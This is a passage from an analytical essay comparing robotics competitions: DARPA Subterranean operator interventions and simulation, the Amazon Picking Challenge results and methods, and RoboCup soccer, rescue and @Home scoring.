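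The second intervention began after almost 22 minutes, because fog filled a tunnel and the software could not plan a path through it. The operator spent ten minutes driving another Spot through the fog using its video feed, then returned it to autonomous control. The robot explored several new areas and reported six more objects before it fell on the rock. Biggie and Heckman suggest that software able to recognise fog could have helped the robot cross by itself. The video feed, a late addition, also let the operator score five objects that the detection software had missed.

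The other three interventions earned no points. Two were precautions to keep robots from wandering out of the entrance, and the third, an attempt to walk a Spot down some stairs, failed because the radio link kept dropping.

Without the eight points, MARBLE would have finished fifth. This probably overstates the operator's effect, since the two robots might have found something else in those 14 minutes. But neither would have crossed the fog alone, so at least that intervention let the team reach ground it could not have reached autonomously. The operator could step in only because the other robots could be left alone for ten minutes. A low share of manual control can therefore hide a large human contribution if the operator intervenes where the software is weakest.

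Operators could also do harm by taking over from the software. CSIRO Data61's tracked robots rolled over several times during cave tests in 2020. Kottege and colleagues found that most of these accidents happened under teleoperation, when the operator forced a robot into places it would not enter autonomously. MARBLE's operator similarly overrode the software at the cave corridor and gained two points. To find out whether operators help on balance, researchers need to compare runs with and without one on the same course.

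### Sixteen missions with and without an operator

Robinson and colleagues, from CSIRO and Monash University, made such a comparison with CSIRO Data61's robots. Four of their 16 missions were one-hour runs from the 2020 cave tests, which they analysed afterwards. Each of these runs had an operator and scored four points. The operators teleoperated robots for only 3.6% of the time, and they gained two extra detections by sending robots to new areas. Because the operators had done so little, the researchers wondered whether the robots needed them at all.

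The other twelve missions were a controlled experiment at CSIRO's test site in Brisbane. Over three days, the researchers built three course layouts from fencing, barriers and barrels, each with 16 hidden objects. On each layout, two expert operators each did a 30-minute run with full control of the robots, then watched a second run without being allowed to direct them. Most runs used two tracked robots and one Spot. People followed the robots on foot and could stop them in an emergency.

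In the autonomous runs, the operator still reviewed the robots' detections and decided which to submit, but unlike in the other runs, he could not correct a wrong type or position.

| Measure, six runs each | With operator | Without operator |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 (94%) | 81 (84%) |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9,455 m | 8,324 m |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
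| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to score | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events, such as a fall | 2 | 3 |

The runs with an operator scored 11% more objects, covered 11% more ground and travelled 14% farther than the autonomous runs. Robinson and colleagues give slightly lower percentages because they divide each difference by the average of the two conditions. The difference in safety events is too small to support a conclusion. Operators rated the runs they controlled as significantly more demanding, both mentally and physically.

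Operators rarely teleoperated the robots directly. For 70% of the mission time, the robots worked autonomously on tasks or areas that the operator had chosen, and for 12% they worked without any direction. The paper gives two figures for direct teleoperation, 1.25% and 7.6% of mission time.

In interviews, the operators gave several reasons for stepping in:

- to save time, especially near the end of a run;
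- to send robots to places likely to contain objects, or to parts of the course they had overlooked;
- to get a robot through a narrow gap or over rough ground;
- to keep robots away from dangerous terrain;
- to send a second robot in case the first failed.

Some of the operators' reasons for intervening had little to do with the robots. One operator said he had wanted to intervene more often because he was in a worse mood than the day before. Another gave "panic" as a reason for switching to the joystick.

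The benefit of having an operator depended on the course. On the first layout, both runs in one pair scored 15 objects, but the run with an operator got there eleven and a half minutes sooner. In a real rescue, those minutes could matter more than the final count. On the second layout, an added obstacle left a gap too narrow for the robots to get through autonomously, but an operator got them through to new ground. On the third layout, all four runs ended with about the same coverage. In the last pair, the autonomous robots scored all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the robots with an operator. After watching these runs, the operators said they trusted the robots more and would intervene less.

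The study has several limits, some of which Robinson and colleagues acknowledge. Both operators were team members with about 100 runs of experience each, so the results may not apply to less practised people. The robots ran at their home test site, where the researchers had already placed radio relays, which removed one of the operator's main jobs in the DARPA final.

The run in which the operator directed the robots always came first. By the second run he had already seen the layout and many of the objects, which may partly explain why he reviewed and submitted detections much faster. The researchers attribute the slower reviews in the first run to directing robots, but the fixed order makes it impossible to separate the two explanations.

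The gap of nine objects also reflects both steering and corrections, since an operator in control could direct the robots and correct their reports. One operator attributed at least one point to a correction. Two objects in an autonomous run counted as misses because they registered after the 30-minute limit. With only six runs in each condition, the gap could easily have been smaller or larger.

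Finally, the courses left little room for an operator to improve the results. The autonomous robots found 84% of the objects in Brisbane, whereas the best teams found 58% in Louisville, and the Brisbane course had no obstacle like the fog MARBLE faced. The experiment is good evidence that these robots could search a moderately difficult course almost as well without an operator as with one, but it probably understates how much an operator helps on a hard course.

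### The simulated competition

The virtual competition removed the human operator. Teams submitted their software, and DARPA ran it on courses the teams had not seen. Teams assembled their robots from a catalogue on a budget of 1,000 credits, which limited how many they could send and how good those could be. Each course had 20 objects and allowed 25 reports, so the software had to choose which detections to report, as operators did in Louisville.

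The virtual competition also produced much more data per team. *UAVs Beneath the Surface* (2022) reports that DARPA ran each finalist's software three times in each of eight virtual worlds and averaged the scores from the 24 runs. Bad luck in a single run had little effect on the result. *NeBula* (2021), an earlier paper by CoSTAR, likewise supports using simulation during development because it yields statistics that are hard to collect with real robots.

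*UAVs Beneath the Surface* describes the physical competition as mainly a test of reliability on difficult terrain and the virtual one as a test of planning, cooperation and efficient coverage of large spaces. The simulator also modeled some robots inaccurately. The Czech and Canadian team CTU-CRAS-NORLAB reports in *System for multi-robotic exploration of underground environments CTU-CRAS-NORLAB* (2021) that its tracked robots were simulated with wheels, which made stairs almost impossible to climb. Its wheeled Husky robot worked better in simulation than in reality. The team also drove the simulated Husky much faster, because a crash could not break an expensive sensor.

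A simulated one-hour run on DARPA's cloud service took the team 30 to 40 hours. CSIRO Data61 found that its own simulator could not run the full group of robots and modelled radio communication poorly, so problems with radio traffic appeared only when the team assembled all its real robots shortly before an event.

*SubTGraph* (2026), a paper on generating underground worlds for testing, reports that virtual teams did better in worlds built from standard tiles than in worlds scanned from real places. The teams had developed their software mainly on the tiles. Their results on the scans were still competitive, but the difference suggests that software can become tuned to a simulator's building blocks, much as robots become tuned to a replica course.

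One of the eight virtual worlds was a scan of the Louisville course, so the virtual and physical competitions shared a course. The scores on it are still not directly comparable, because the virtual teams had different robots, fewer objects to find and no operator. Running the same software on the scan and in the cavern would test the simulator much better than comparing these scores.

CSIRO Data61 compared simulated and real performance on a single skill. It trained software by trial and error to drive a tracked robot through narrow gaps. The software succeeded in 93% of attempts in simulation and 73% on the real robot. The team used a conventional planner in the final because it did not trust the trained software on a course unlike its training data. The team had expected to need the planner mainly for doorways, but the tunnels in Louisville were so narrow that the tracked robots relied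 on it for 21% of their driving time.

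## The Amazon Picking Challenge, 2015 to 2017

Once a run had started in Amazon's contest, a real robot had to find each product, pick it up and put it down without human help. The virtual half of the Subterranean Challenge also removed the operator, but only in simulation.

The first contest took place in Seattle in May 2015, about a week before the Robotics Challenge finals. Amazon had bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and already used robots to carry whole shelves to its workers, but the workers still picked each product by hand. In the contest, a robot stood in front of one of these shelves and had 20 minutes to move 12 target products from 12 bins into a container. The 25 possible products included a rubber duck, a packet of Oreo cookies and a wire-mesh pencil cup that most sensors could not make out. The robot received a text file listing the products in each bin, but not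 how they were arranged.

### How the winner scored 148 points

All five shelf arrangements offered 190 points. The bins account for 180 of them, which leaves 10 for bonuses.

| Result | Points each | Number per arrangement | Points available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target taken from a bin with no other product | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| Target taken from a bin with one other product | 15 | 6 | 90 |
| Target taken from a bin with two or more others | 20 | 3 | 60 |
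| Bonus for a difficult product | 1 to 3 | varies | 10 |
| Target dropped | −3 | | |
| Product damaged | −5 | | |
| Wrong product removed | −12 | | |

The winning team, RBO from the Technische Universität Berlin, picked ten targets and one wrong product, and Correll and colleagues list no drops for it. The team scored 148 points after a 12-point penalty for the wrong product. If the judges deducted nothing for damage, the ten targets were worth 160 points and the two it missed were worth 30 together. The published results do not show which bins the missed targets were in. One was probably a spark plug, because *Lessons from the Amazon Picking Challenge*, by Eppner, Höfer and colleagues, reports that the team's robot reached for the spark plug and picked up a different item.

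Wrong picks hurt Team K far more. The four targets it picked earned 54 points before deductions, which would have been enough for third place, but three wrong products and a drop reduced its score to 15 and put it eighth. The robot identified products only after picking them up, and was supposed to put the wrong ones back.

### What stopped the other teams

RBO won $20,000, according to Robotics 24/7's *German university wins inaugural Amazon Picking Challenge* (2015). The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) came second with seven targets and 88 points, and Team Grizzly came third with three targets and 35 points. The 26 teams together picked 36 correct products out of a possible 312, and RBO and MIT picked almost half of the 36. About half the teams scored nothing, including two that never got their robots working well enough to attempt a run.

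Many of these robots had good components. Team A.R.'s robot had looked very promising in warm-ups. In the arrangement the team drew, a glue bottle stood alone in the lower left bin. It should have been an easy 10 points, and glue was the product robots picked most often in the contest. But the planned path to that bin turned the gripper so far that its vacuum hose wound around the arm. The team's planning software did not adequately account for the hose, and the team had not encountered this case in testing. The team finished with one pick and 11 points.

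Other teams had not modelled the lip at the front of the shelf, so their grippers had trouble getting into the bins. The lighting in the convention hall interfered with some cameras, and Duke University's team taped an umbrella to the top of its robot to block the overhead lights. Some teams changed their software at the last minute and broke it. Correll and colleagues give these as examples and do not count how many teams each problem affected.

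The products varied too, although the organisers had chosen and ordered them in advance. Some rubber ducks came in a plastic bag, which greatly affected the robots' vision. The crayon boxes had two designs, and the plastic cups came stacked in different colour orders. A slightly longer drill bit had caused similar trouble at the Robotics Challenge. Amazon's organisers let each team choose which variant to use. This was fair to the teams, but it removed a difficulty that a warehouse robot would have to handle by itself.

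### Suction and feedback against planning

RBO's robot was an arm on a wheeled base that picked up products with a vacuum cleaner. The team fitted a suction cup to the end of a crevice nozzle, which was thin enough to slip between products and could lift 1.5 kilograms.

Four-fifths of the teams used motion planning, in which software calculates a collision-free path from a model of the scene before the arm moves. RBO relied on feedback control instead, adjusting the movement as sensor readings came in. The robot chose between two stored movements, one from above and one from the side, and pushed the nozzle into the product until the product pressed against the floor or wall of the bin. This contact brought the product and the nozzle together, so an error of a centimetre or so in the camera's estimate of the product's position mattered less. The control program had 50 possible transitions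 between steps, 34 of which dealt with errors. If the arm touched the shelf unexpectedly, for example, it withdrew and tried that product again later.

Suction also simplified the problem. Fingers have to press on opposite sides of an object, whereas a suction cup needs only one patch of surface. A vacuum cleaner keeps pulling air even if the seal leaks. Eight of the nine teams that reported using suction scored points, compared with five of the other sixteen that answered the survey.

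The evidence for feedback is weaker. RBO and MIT used it extensively, but Grizzly placed third without any reactive control. Correll and colleagues decline to say which approach is better.

Both choices suited this shelf, which was unusually easy. Products stood side by side with space around them, whereas a real warehouse bin may hold dozens in close contact. A robot can pull a free-standing book straight out but must loosen a wedged one before gripping it. Only two of the 25 products, the mesh cup and a set of foam balls, were hard to lift by suction. The scoring may also have made suction look better than it was. Robots picked each of the two soft-cover books three times, in several cases by lifting one cover and leaving the pages dangling, which Correll and colleagues note could damage a book.

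RBO's method failed even on the sparse shelf when a product had to be turned. In later trials, its robot failed in all eight attempts to remove a large box that had to be tilted to clear the shelf's lip. Eppner and colleagues concluded that this task should be handled with motion planning.

### Thirty picks an hour

Correll and colleagues put the best robot at about 30 picks an hour with a 16% failure rate. They estimate that a person does a harder version of the task at about 400 picks an hour with minimal errors. The human rate is rough, since elsewhere they give 5 to 10 seconds per item, or 360 to 720 picks an hour. By either estimate, people are more than ten times as fast as the robot.

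The robot's figures come from a single contest run, in which RBO picked ten of twelve targets in 20 minutes. The team also reports ten trials, which seem to include the contest run, with two on each of the five arrangements. Over these 200 minutes, the robot picked 85 of 120 targets, or about 26 an hour, with a failure rate of 29%. Its average score was 117.6, well below its contest score of 148, and in one trial it scored 72, which would have put it behind MIT.

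Of the 35 failures, 13 came from mistakes in recognising objects, nine from bulky products that got stuck, and nine from spark plugs. The robot missed the spark plug in nine of ten attempts because it did not check the arm's aim during the reach. More feedback could have corrected the aim.

### Fuller bins in 2016

For the second contest, Amazon chose 16 teams, raised the number of products to 39 and packed the bins more tightly, so that some products partly hid others. It cut the time to 15 minutes and added a stowing task, in which the robot moved 12 products from a container to the shelf.

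Team Delft, from the Netherlands, won both tasks in 2016. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (Hernandez, Bharatheesha and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that used suction, as RBO's had, but controlled its movement differently. It photographed the bin, planned a complete path that touched nothing except the target, and then followed that path. Because a robot that relied on planning won in 2016, it is hard to argue from the 2015 result that feedback is generally better.

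Delft's method was weak in cluttered bins because the software treated contact with any other product as a collision. In a full bin, it rejected many grasps because it could find no clear path. The robot moved obstructing products to other bins five times, which made two more picks possible, but sometimes two products blocked access to each other. The team concluded that a reliable robot would need a gripper that could give way and sense force.

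Delft picked nine of the 12 targets and scored 105 of 185 points. It tied with the Japanese team PFN and won because it had made its first pick sooner. The ten best teams averaged 38% more points for picking than in 2015, but the task had become harder for the leaders, and the top score fell from 78% of the points available to 57%.

Stowing was much easier, because products on top of an open container are easy to reach and the robot could push them into the bins without looking. Delft stowed 11 of 12 in just over seven minutes. Hernandez and colleagues estimate the robot's speed at about 100 items an hour. That fits the stowing run, but in the picking run the robot picked only about 37 an hour, not much faster than RBO.

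The rules also allowed robots to score with items they had dropped. Delft's closest rivals placed the container below the shelf and started by moving a board into position as a ramp, so that anything they dropped slid into the container. This could raise a robot's score even if its grip was no better.

### Unseen products in 2017

In 2017 Amazon renamed the event the Amazon Robotics Challenge and held it in Nagoya, Japan. Half the products in each run were new to the teams, who received them 45 minutes beforehand. *Design of a Multi-Modal End-Effector and Grasping System* (2017) reports that teams earned bonus points for handling the new products.

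An Australian team, ACRV, won with Cartman, a robot that moved along straight rails like a large 3D printer. The team photographed each new product in seven poses, which took about seven minutes in all (Morrison, Tow and colleagues, 2017, *Cartman*). It then spent the remaining half hour or so retraining the robot's recognition software.

Amazon also made the task easier by letting teams build their own storage in 2017, a change described in *Fast Object Learning and Dual-arm Coordination for Cluttered Stowing, Picking, and Packing* (2018). ACRV used two open-topped boxes and picked from above, which avoided the narrow, deep bins that had caused so much trouble in 2016. *Robotic Pick-and-Place of Novel Objects in Clutter with Multi-Affordance Grasping* (2017) reports that a joint team from MIT and Princeton brought recognition close to perfect by putting green screens behind the products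 and using product weights supplied by Amazon. Because the task became easier, comparing scores from 2016 and 2017 cannot show how much the robots improved.

Eight teams reached a 30-minute final that combined stowing and picking. Morrison and colleagues reconstructed each run from video and scoresheets.

| Team | Successful grasps | Time per attempt | Penalties / items moved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
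| ACRV | 33 of 52 (63%) | 30 s | 1 / 23 | 272 |
| NimbRo Picking | 33 of 57 (58%) | 29 s | 0 / 22 | 235 |
| Nanyang | 23 of 43 (53%) | 32 s | 1 / 25 | 225 |
| IITK-TCS | 19 of 24 (79%) | 40 s | 3 / 20 | 170 |
| MIT-Princeton | 43 of 65 (66%) | 25 s | 0 / 15 | 115 |
| NAIST-Panasonic | 21 of 43 (49%) | 35 s | 5 / 15 | 90 |
| IFL PiRo | 18 of 23 (78%) | 59 s | 7 / 14 | 30 |
| Applied Robotics | 3 of 6 (50%) | 101 s | 0 / 2 | 20 |

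Scores diverged mainly in the picking phase, when the remaining targets lay under other products and several teams gave up. Cartman moved unwanted products aside until it found the last target, and was the only robot to pick every ordered product that was available. Neither speed nor grasping decided the ranking. MIT-Princeton was fastest, incurred no penalties and had won the separate stowing task, but came fifth.

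Morrison and colleagues credit much of the win to the robot's ability to recover from mistakes. Scales under the containers weighed each product as the robot lifted it. If the weight did not match the product the camera had identified, the robot checked which product the weight did match or looked again. The year before, the team had finished 6th in picking and 14th in stowing. It then practised whole tasks and set up situations to make the robot fail.

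In a separate test lasting 7.2 hours, Cartman made 863 grasp attempts, of which 241 failed. It recovered from all but ten of the failures by itself. In some of the ten, the camera system misidentified a product, and the scales missed the error because the wrong product weighed the same as the right one. People also had to step in once for a slipped drive belt, which brought the rate to about one intervention every 40 minutes. The test used 17 products and left out the mesh cup, which Cartman could not pick up when it lay on its side.

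The team compares Cartman's "about 120 picks/hour" with 400 for a person, but the 120 includes failed attempts. The robot made about 86 successful grasps an hour in the long test. In the final, it stowed 14 products and picked nine in 27 minutes, or about 51 products an hour.

### The objection to Amazon's role

Some researchers complained that a rich company was diverting publicly funded laboratories towards its own research needs while spending disproportionately little, according to Correll and colleagues, two of whom had helped organise the contest. They reply only that people had made similar arguments about the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and that any funded contest probably has this problem. DARPA is a public agency, so the comparison does not fully answer a complaint about private benefit.

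The 25 teams that answered the 2015 survey had 157 members, half of them graduate students, and 21 of the teams were purely academic. Split among all 157 members, the $20,000 prize would come to about $127 each. Amazon also paid travel grants, and robot manufacturers lent equipment.

It is harder to judge whether Amazon steered the research. Picking objects out of clutter is useful well beyond warehouses, and the rules required teams to publish their software and designs, so Amazon's competitors could use them too. Correll and colleagues believe this requirement kept companies from entering. The competition may have disadvantaged the graduate students more, because much of the work was integrating components, and the researchers were unsure whether their field valued integration as highly as new methods when deciding what to publish.

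### Warehouse robots in 2025 and 2026

Amazon now uses robots for both of the contest's tasks, on shelves far fuller than those of 2015. *Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) analysed 100,000 attempts by Amazon's stowing robots in a working warehouse. The robots put the product away correctly in 85.9% of attempts. In 9.3% they kept hold of it and could try again, in 3.8% something fell on the floor, and in 0.2% they damaged something.

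In March 2025 these robots stowed 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people on the same floor. The comparison leaves out the work of the person who checks every item first and feeds three robots at a time. At their speed and error rate, each robot would also drop about ten items an hour. The contest deducted 3 points for a drop, but in a warehouse someone has to deal with the dropped item.

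The stowing robot's design helps show which of the 2015 winner's methods were sound and which worked because the shelf was sparse. Its engineers chose a gripper that squeezes products between two small conveyor belts, partly because suction can pull boxes apart and crease books. Like the 2015 winner, the robot uses feedback from contact. It pushes products aside with a thin metal plank and measures the resistance to estimate how much room it has made. Estimates from the cameras alone were on average 36 millimetres too low. Those that included touch were almost exactly right on average, though individual estimates still varied widely.

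Taking products out is still harder to automate. 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, gives results for Vulcan, Amazon's robot for the highest and lowest bins. From January to March 2025, Vulcan succeeded in 4,690 of 5,157 attempts to extract a product, or 90.9%. But it passed about 19.4% of requests to people because its software could not find a workable plan. If the 5,157 attempts exclude those requests, Vulcan completed only about 73% of all requests. Each failure can also require an extra trip to bring the whole shelf to a station where a person takes the product out.

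Sealed parcels are easier to pick, and Amazon's Robin arms were already sorting several million a day in 2023, according to *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023). But in October 2026 only a few thousand of Amazon's more than one million robots could grasp products or parcels; most of the rest moved things around. The company expected to more than double the number of arms during 2026 and to extend its use of Vulcan in 2027.

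Such plans do not always last. In October 2025, Amazon announced Blue Jay, a system that coordinates several arms, on its own site (Greenawalt, 2025, *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna, Amazon’s latest robotics and AI technology*). Four months later, Amazon added a note to the same page saying that it no longer uses Blue Jay in its operations.

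## RoboCup: a yearly competition whose rules keep getting harder

RoboCup has run since 1997, whereas Amazon's contest ran for three years and DARPA ended each of its challenges after a few events. RoboCup's organisers can therefore change a rule, see what fails and adjust the rule the next year. The competition's ultimate goal is for fully autonomous humanoid robots to beat the human World Cup champions by 2050 under official soccer rules (Genter, Laue and Stone, 2016, *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*).

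RoboCup has three main kinds of league. In soccer, nobody may direct the robots during a match, and an official's computer sends them only game events, such as goals and penalties. In rescue, operators may steer robots through a mock disaster site. In RoboCup@Home, which began in 2006, robots do household tasks autonomously in a mock apartment and take requests by speech or gesture.

### What broke when the soccer rules changed

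Many soccer robots used to find the ball and the goals by sorting the pixels of a camera image into colours and looking for a patch of orange or yellow. In 2015 the Humanoid League removed most of these colours. *RoboCup 2016 Humanoid TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018), by a team from the University of Bonn, lists the changes: the ball only had to be at least half white, the goalposts at both ends became white, and artificial grass replaced the green carpet. The organisers painted the field lines onto the grass, where they no longer looked clearly white.

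According to *A Monocular Vision System for Playing Soccer in Low Color Information Environments* (2018), these changes made the simple colour methods unsuitable. The faint lines were a particular problem because robots used them to locate themselves. The paper's replacement method relied more on brightness and texture, and its developers report that it worked well at RoboCup 2015. The new surface also made walking harder.

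Lighting changed more gradually. In the Standard Platform League, every team used the same small humanoid, the NAO, so the league was essentially a software contest. As the league moved towards natural light, teams could no longer rely on colour settings tuned to the venue's lamps. *Machine Learning for Realistic Ball Detection in RoboCup SPL* (2017) describes a learned ball detector that needed no colour calibration. One team used it at the 2017 German Open.

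The organisers also enlarged the teams. Robots in the TeenSize class, 80 to 140 centimetres tall, began playing two against two in 2010 and three against three in 2017. The larger AdultSize robots moved to two against two on a bigger field in 2019. Rodriguez, Farazi and colleagues (2019) explain in *RoboCup 2019 AdultSize Winner NimbRo* that this change forced teams to work on coordination.

By 2017, the rules required robots to get up on their own after a fall, whereas teams at the Robotics Challenge could have people lift theirs. NimbRo therefore upgraded an old robot called Dynaped so that it could get up from its front or its back, as *Advanced Soccer Skills and Team Play of RoboCup 2017 TeenSize Winner NimbRo* (2018) describes.

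In soccer, faults reduce a team's playing time. A robot with a time penalty leaves the field, and its teammates play on without it until it returns. This hurts a small team more, since a team of three loses a third of its players and a team of eleven loses less than a tenth. Hasselbring, Laue and colleagues (2026) explain in *B-Human '26* how their team from Bremen prepares for missing and fallen robots. When a field player is missing, its neighbours cover larger areas. A fall takes one player out of play only until it gets up, and the software adds that delay to the robot's estimated time to the ball, so a teammate may go instead.

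### Playing with robots from other teams

A soccer team normally programs all its own robots, so they share the same plans. In 2013 RoboCup added a drop-in player contest, in which each robot plays alongside robots that other teams have programmed. Organisers asked the teams not to coordinate in advance and announced the line-ups between 30 minutes and several hours before each match. The robots also had to decide which of them would keep goal, and the first to enter its own penalty area received the goalkeeper's privileges.

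In the Standard Platform League, the contest grew from six teams and four games in 2013 to 27 teams and 19 games in 2015. Organisers also had to get the robots to communicate with each other. A common message format was optional in 2013 and compulsory in 2014, but nobody checked compliance until 2015, when organisers used software to keep out any robot that wasn't sending all the required information. The optional format had failed in one of the simulated leagues. In *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*, MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) describe how their simulated players could check teammates' reports and ignore unreliable ones, but no other team used the format.

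Goals are a poor measure of one robot's contribution to a team of five, so in the Standard Platform League three judges also gave each robot up to ten points for teamwork. They were supposed to disregard its individual skill. In 2013 B-Human came first on both goal difference and the judges' scores, and no team's two rankings differed by more than two places. The results also resembled those of the main tournament. Good soccer teams may also be good at cooperating, or the judges may have been unable to separate teamwork from skill.

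In the 2023 AdultSize drop-in games, the sides that included NimbRo's robots won four games by a combined 26 to 0, and *RoboCup 2023 Humanoid AdultSize Winner NimbRo* (2024) reports that NimbRo's robots scored all 26 goals. Only four teams took part in the AdultSize league that year. When one team is so much stronger than the others, its robots hardly need their teammates, so the games reveal little about cooperation.

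Chance also affected the rankings. After the 2013 event, MacAlpine and colleagues used the teams' released software to replay the two-dimensional simulated contest, with 4,200 games covering every combination of teams instead of the original seven. The last of the nine teams rose to third, the seventh fell to last, and the top two kept their places. In the three-dimensional league, which had originally played four games, a replay of 630 moved the researchers' own team from joint seventh of ten to second and dropped the winner to fourth. The computers differed from those at the event, which may have changed how some players behaved. Even so, the original games were clearly too few to rank most of these teams, and nobody can replay a contest between physical robots thousands of times.

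### Larger robots and teams of eleven in 2026

In 2026 RoboCup merged the Standard Platform League and the Humanoid League into a Humanoid Soccer League with divisions by size and weight. B-Human replaced its NAOs with the Booster K1, which is about twice as large and more than three times as heavy. The team had started working with another Booster robot, the T1, in 2025.

B-Human kept much of its software after the move. The code that estimates the positions of the ball and players needed only small adjustments. The team had to replace its detectors for the ball and other robots because both looked different in the new league. It used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to train the robots to walk, kick and stand up. It still had no reliable detector for the goals, which had been easy to find when they were yellow, so the robots worked out their position from the lines, the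 penalty spots and the centre circle.

Larger teams made one part of the software too slow. Each robot assigns players to positions so that the longest walk any player has to make is as short as possible. If several arrangements tie, it compares the second-longest walk, and so on. The old program tried every arrangement. With six field players there are 720, but with ten there are more than 3.6 million, and checking them all took about 150 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robots process 60 camera images a second, which leaves less than 17 milliseconds for each.

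The team solved this by sorting all the distances between players and positions from shortest to longest and replacing them with powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). Each number is larger than all the smaller ones combined, so the arrangement with the lowest total also keeps the longest walk as short as possible. A standard algorithm finds this arrangement about 7,000 times faster than the old method.

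At RoboCup 2026, B-Human won all eight of its Middle Division matches, scoring 73 goals and conceding 3. The matches were three-against-three or five-against-five. B-Human also played HTWK Robots in a demonstration that Hasselbring and colleagues call the world's first eleven-against-eleven humanoid match. B-Human credits its success to the team-play software it had built for the NAO and to a new walk that reached 2 metres per second. Like many other teams, it had had the robots for less than six months, so part of its lead may come from having more earlier work to carry over.

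RoboCup relaxed one rule in 2026, allowing teams to send up to 12,000 messages per match, ten times as many as in the last years of the Standard Platform League. B-Human kept the methods it had developed under the old limit, partly because the organisers might lower the limit again and partly because wireless links often fail at competitions.

### Rescue operators who lost track of their robots

Rescue contests reveal a different weakness, because a person drives the robots. *Evaluation of Human-Robot Interaction Awareness in Search and Rescue* (Scholtz, Young and colleagues, 2004) analysed 12 runs by the top three teams at RoboCup 2003 in Padua, each with one remote operator. The researchers filmed the robots and the operators' screens, then looked for critical incidents, moments when a robot could have damaged itself, a victim or its surroundings.

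| Incident | Team A | Team B | Team C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle stopped or hindered the robot | 6 | 9 | 11 |
| Robot slid or bumped into something in a tight or difficult spot | 4 | 1 | 10 |
| Robot tipped, unstable or with impaired sensors | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 12 | 26 |

That is more than four incidents per run. Operators often did not know why their robot had stopped. They could infer that it was stuck when the video stayed the same or when they heard the motors revving, but they could not tell from either clue what was holding it. Team A's operator could tilt a camera down to see the front wheels next to an obstacle, which helped the robot squeeze through very narrow gaps.

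Scholtz and colleagues attribute every incident to the operator's poor awareness of the robot or its surroundings. Their method made this result likely. They classified each incident by the kind of awareness that was missing, and most of the other kinds could not apply to a single operator driving a robot. They had no category for incidents caused by a robot's poor grip. Team B's operator had the least information on screen but the fewest incidents. The researchers note that the team's robot was impressively mobile, so better hardware can evidently make up for some of what an operator cannot see.

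Yanco and Drury, in *Rescuing Interfaces*, found similar problems at the AAAI rescue contests of 2002 to 2004. One operator drove for several minutes without realising the camera was pointing off-centre. Robots without a rear camera hit more things behind them. The display often gave the operator too little information to notice that an incident had occurred. Nearly all the operators had developed the systems themselves, so rescue workers would probably have found the systems harder to use.

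One team, labelled Team C in this study too, reached the finals in all three years. In 2002 its operator mostly used a text display with 14 windows, and by 2004 the operator had a single window with a much larger video picture. The number of victims found per run rose only slightly, from 2.7 to 3.0, but minor penalties for collisions or damage fell from 2.0 per run to 0.2. The operator also had more practice by then and had switched from a keyboard to a joystick, so the display may not be the only reason for the improvement.

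Over the same period, the team made its robots less autonomous. Most teams preferred teleoperation, and the rules gave them no incentive to use autonomy. The one fully autonomous finalist in 2004 found 1.3 victims per run, fewer than half of Team C's total. Yanco and Drury suggested cutting the radio link for part of each run so that only autonomous robots could keep searching. DARPA later did something similar in the Robotics Challenge.

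The organisers had already tried to encourage autonomy with points. In 2002 they gave a bonus when different robots found different victims, hoping that several robots would search at once. Instead, operators drove one robot to a victim, then switched to the next robot. The organisers dropped the bonus the following year. Another rule divided a team's score by its number of operators. Because of this rule, a team that had designed its controls for two people used only one in 2004, and that operator had to walk between two control stations.

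### How RoboCup@Home scored nine abilities

In its first two years, RoboCup@Home gave points only for completing a whole task, so a robot that failed at the last step scored the same as one that never started. In 2008 the organisers divided each test into phases. A robot had to complete the phases in order and earned points for each one.

Iocchi, Holz and colleagues (2015), in *RoboCup@Home*, used these points to estimate how well teams performed at nine abilities. They gave each ability a weight in each phase. For example, if a phase was worth 100 points and they judged it to be 70% navigation and 30% person tracking, a robot that completed it earned 70 points for navigation and 30 for tracking. A team's score for an ability was

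points earned for that ability ÷ points available for that ability

across all the tests. The weights were the researchers' own estimates, and they used the same ones for every team although robots solved the tasks differently.

The table shows the best score among the finalists for each ability, in per cent. The last column gives the finalists' average in 2014.

| Ability | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | Average 2014 |
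|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 40 | 47 | 33 | 61 | 52 | 27 | 76 | 47 |
| Mapping | 100 | 100 | 21 | 33 | 10 | 26 | 97 | 31 |
| Person recognition | 32 | 69 | 57 | 48 | 62 | 51 | 66 | 36 |
| Person tracking | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 62 | 51 | 73 | 64 |
| Object recognition | 29 | 39 | 6 | 35 | 56 | 37 | 97 | 26 |
| Object manipulation | 3 | 48 | 29 | 49 | 73 | 45 | 93 | 27 |
| Speech recognition | 87 | 89 | 50 | 76 | 90 | 46 | 60 | 47 |
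| Gesture recognition | 0 | 0 | 62 | 100 | 88 | 44 | 84 | 40 |
| Cognition | – | – | 17 | 68 | 32 | 36 | 31 | 22 |

Handling objects improved most, from almost nothing to 93% for the best team, even though the tasks became harder. Gesture recognition improved sharply in 2010, after the organisers made people communicate with the robot from a distance, where speech was unreliable. Until then, no finalist had scored anything for gestures.

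Progress stalled in cognition, which here means working out what a person wants and planning how to do it. The organisers tested it with randomly generated commands. A robot might be told "bring me a drink" without being told which drink or where to find it, or be sent for an object that was not where the person said it was. Teams could not script the whole solution beforehand, as they could for other tests. The best score fell from 68% in 2011 to 31% in 2014.

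The phases made some abilities look worse than they were, because a robot that failed early could not show what it did well. *Trends, Challenges and Adopted Strategies in RoboCup@Home* (Matamoros, Seib and Paulus, 2019) describes robots that did not notice the door opening or misheard the first command. Some of these teams were good at handling objects or recognising people but left without showing it.

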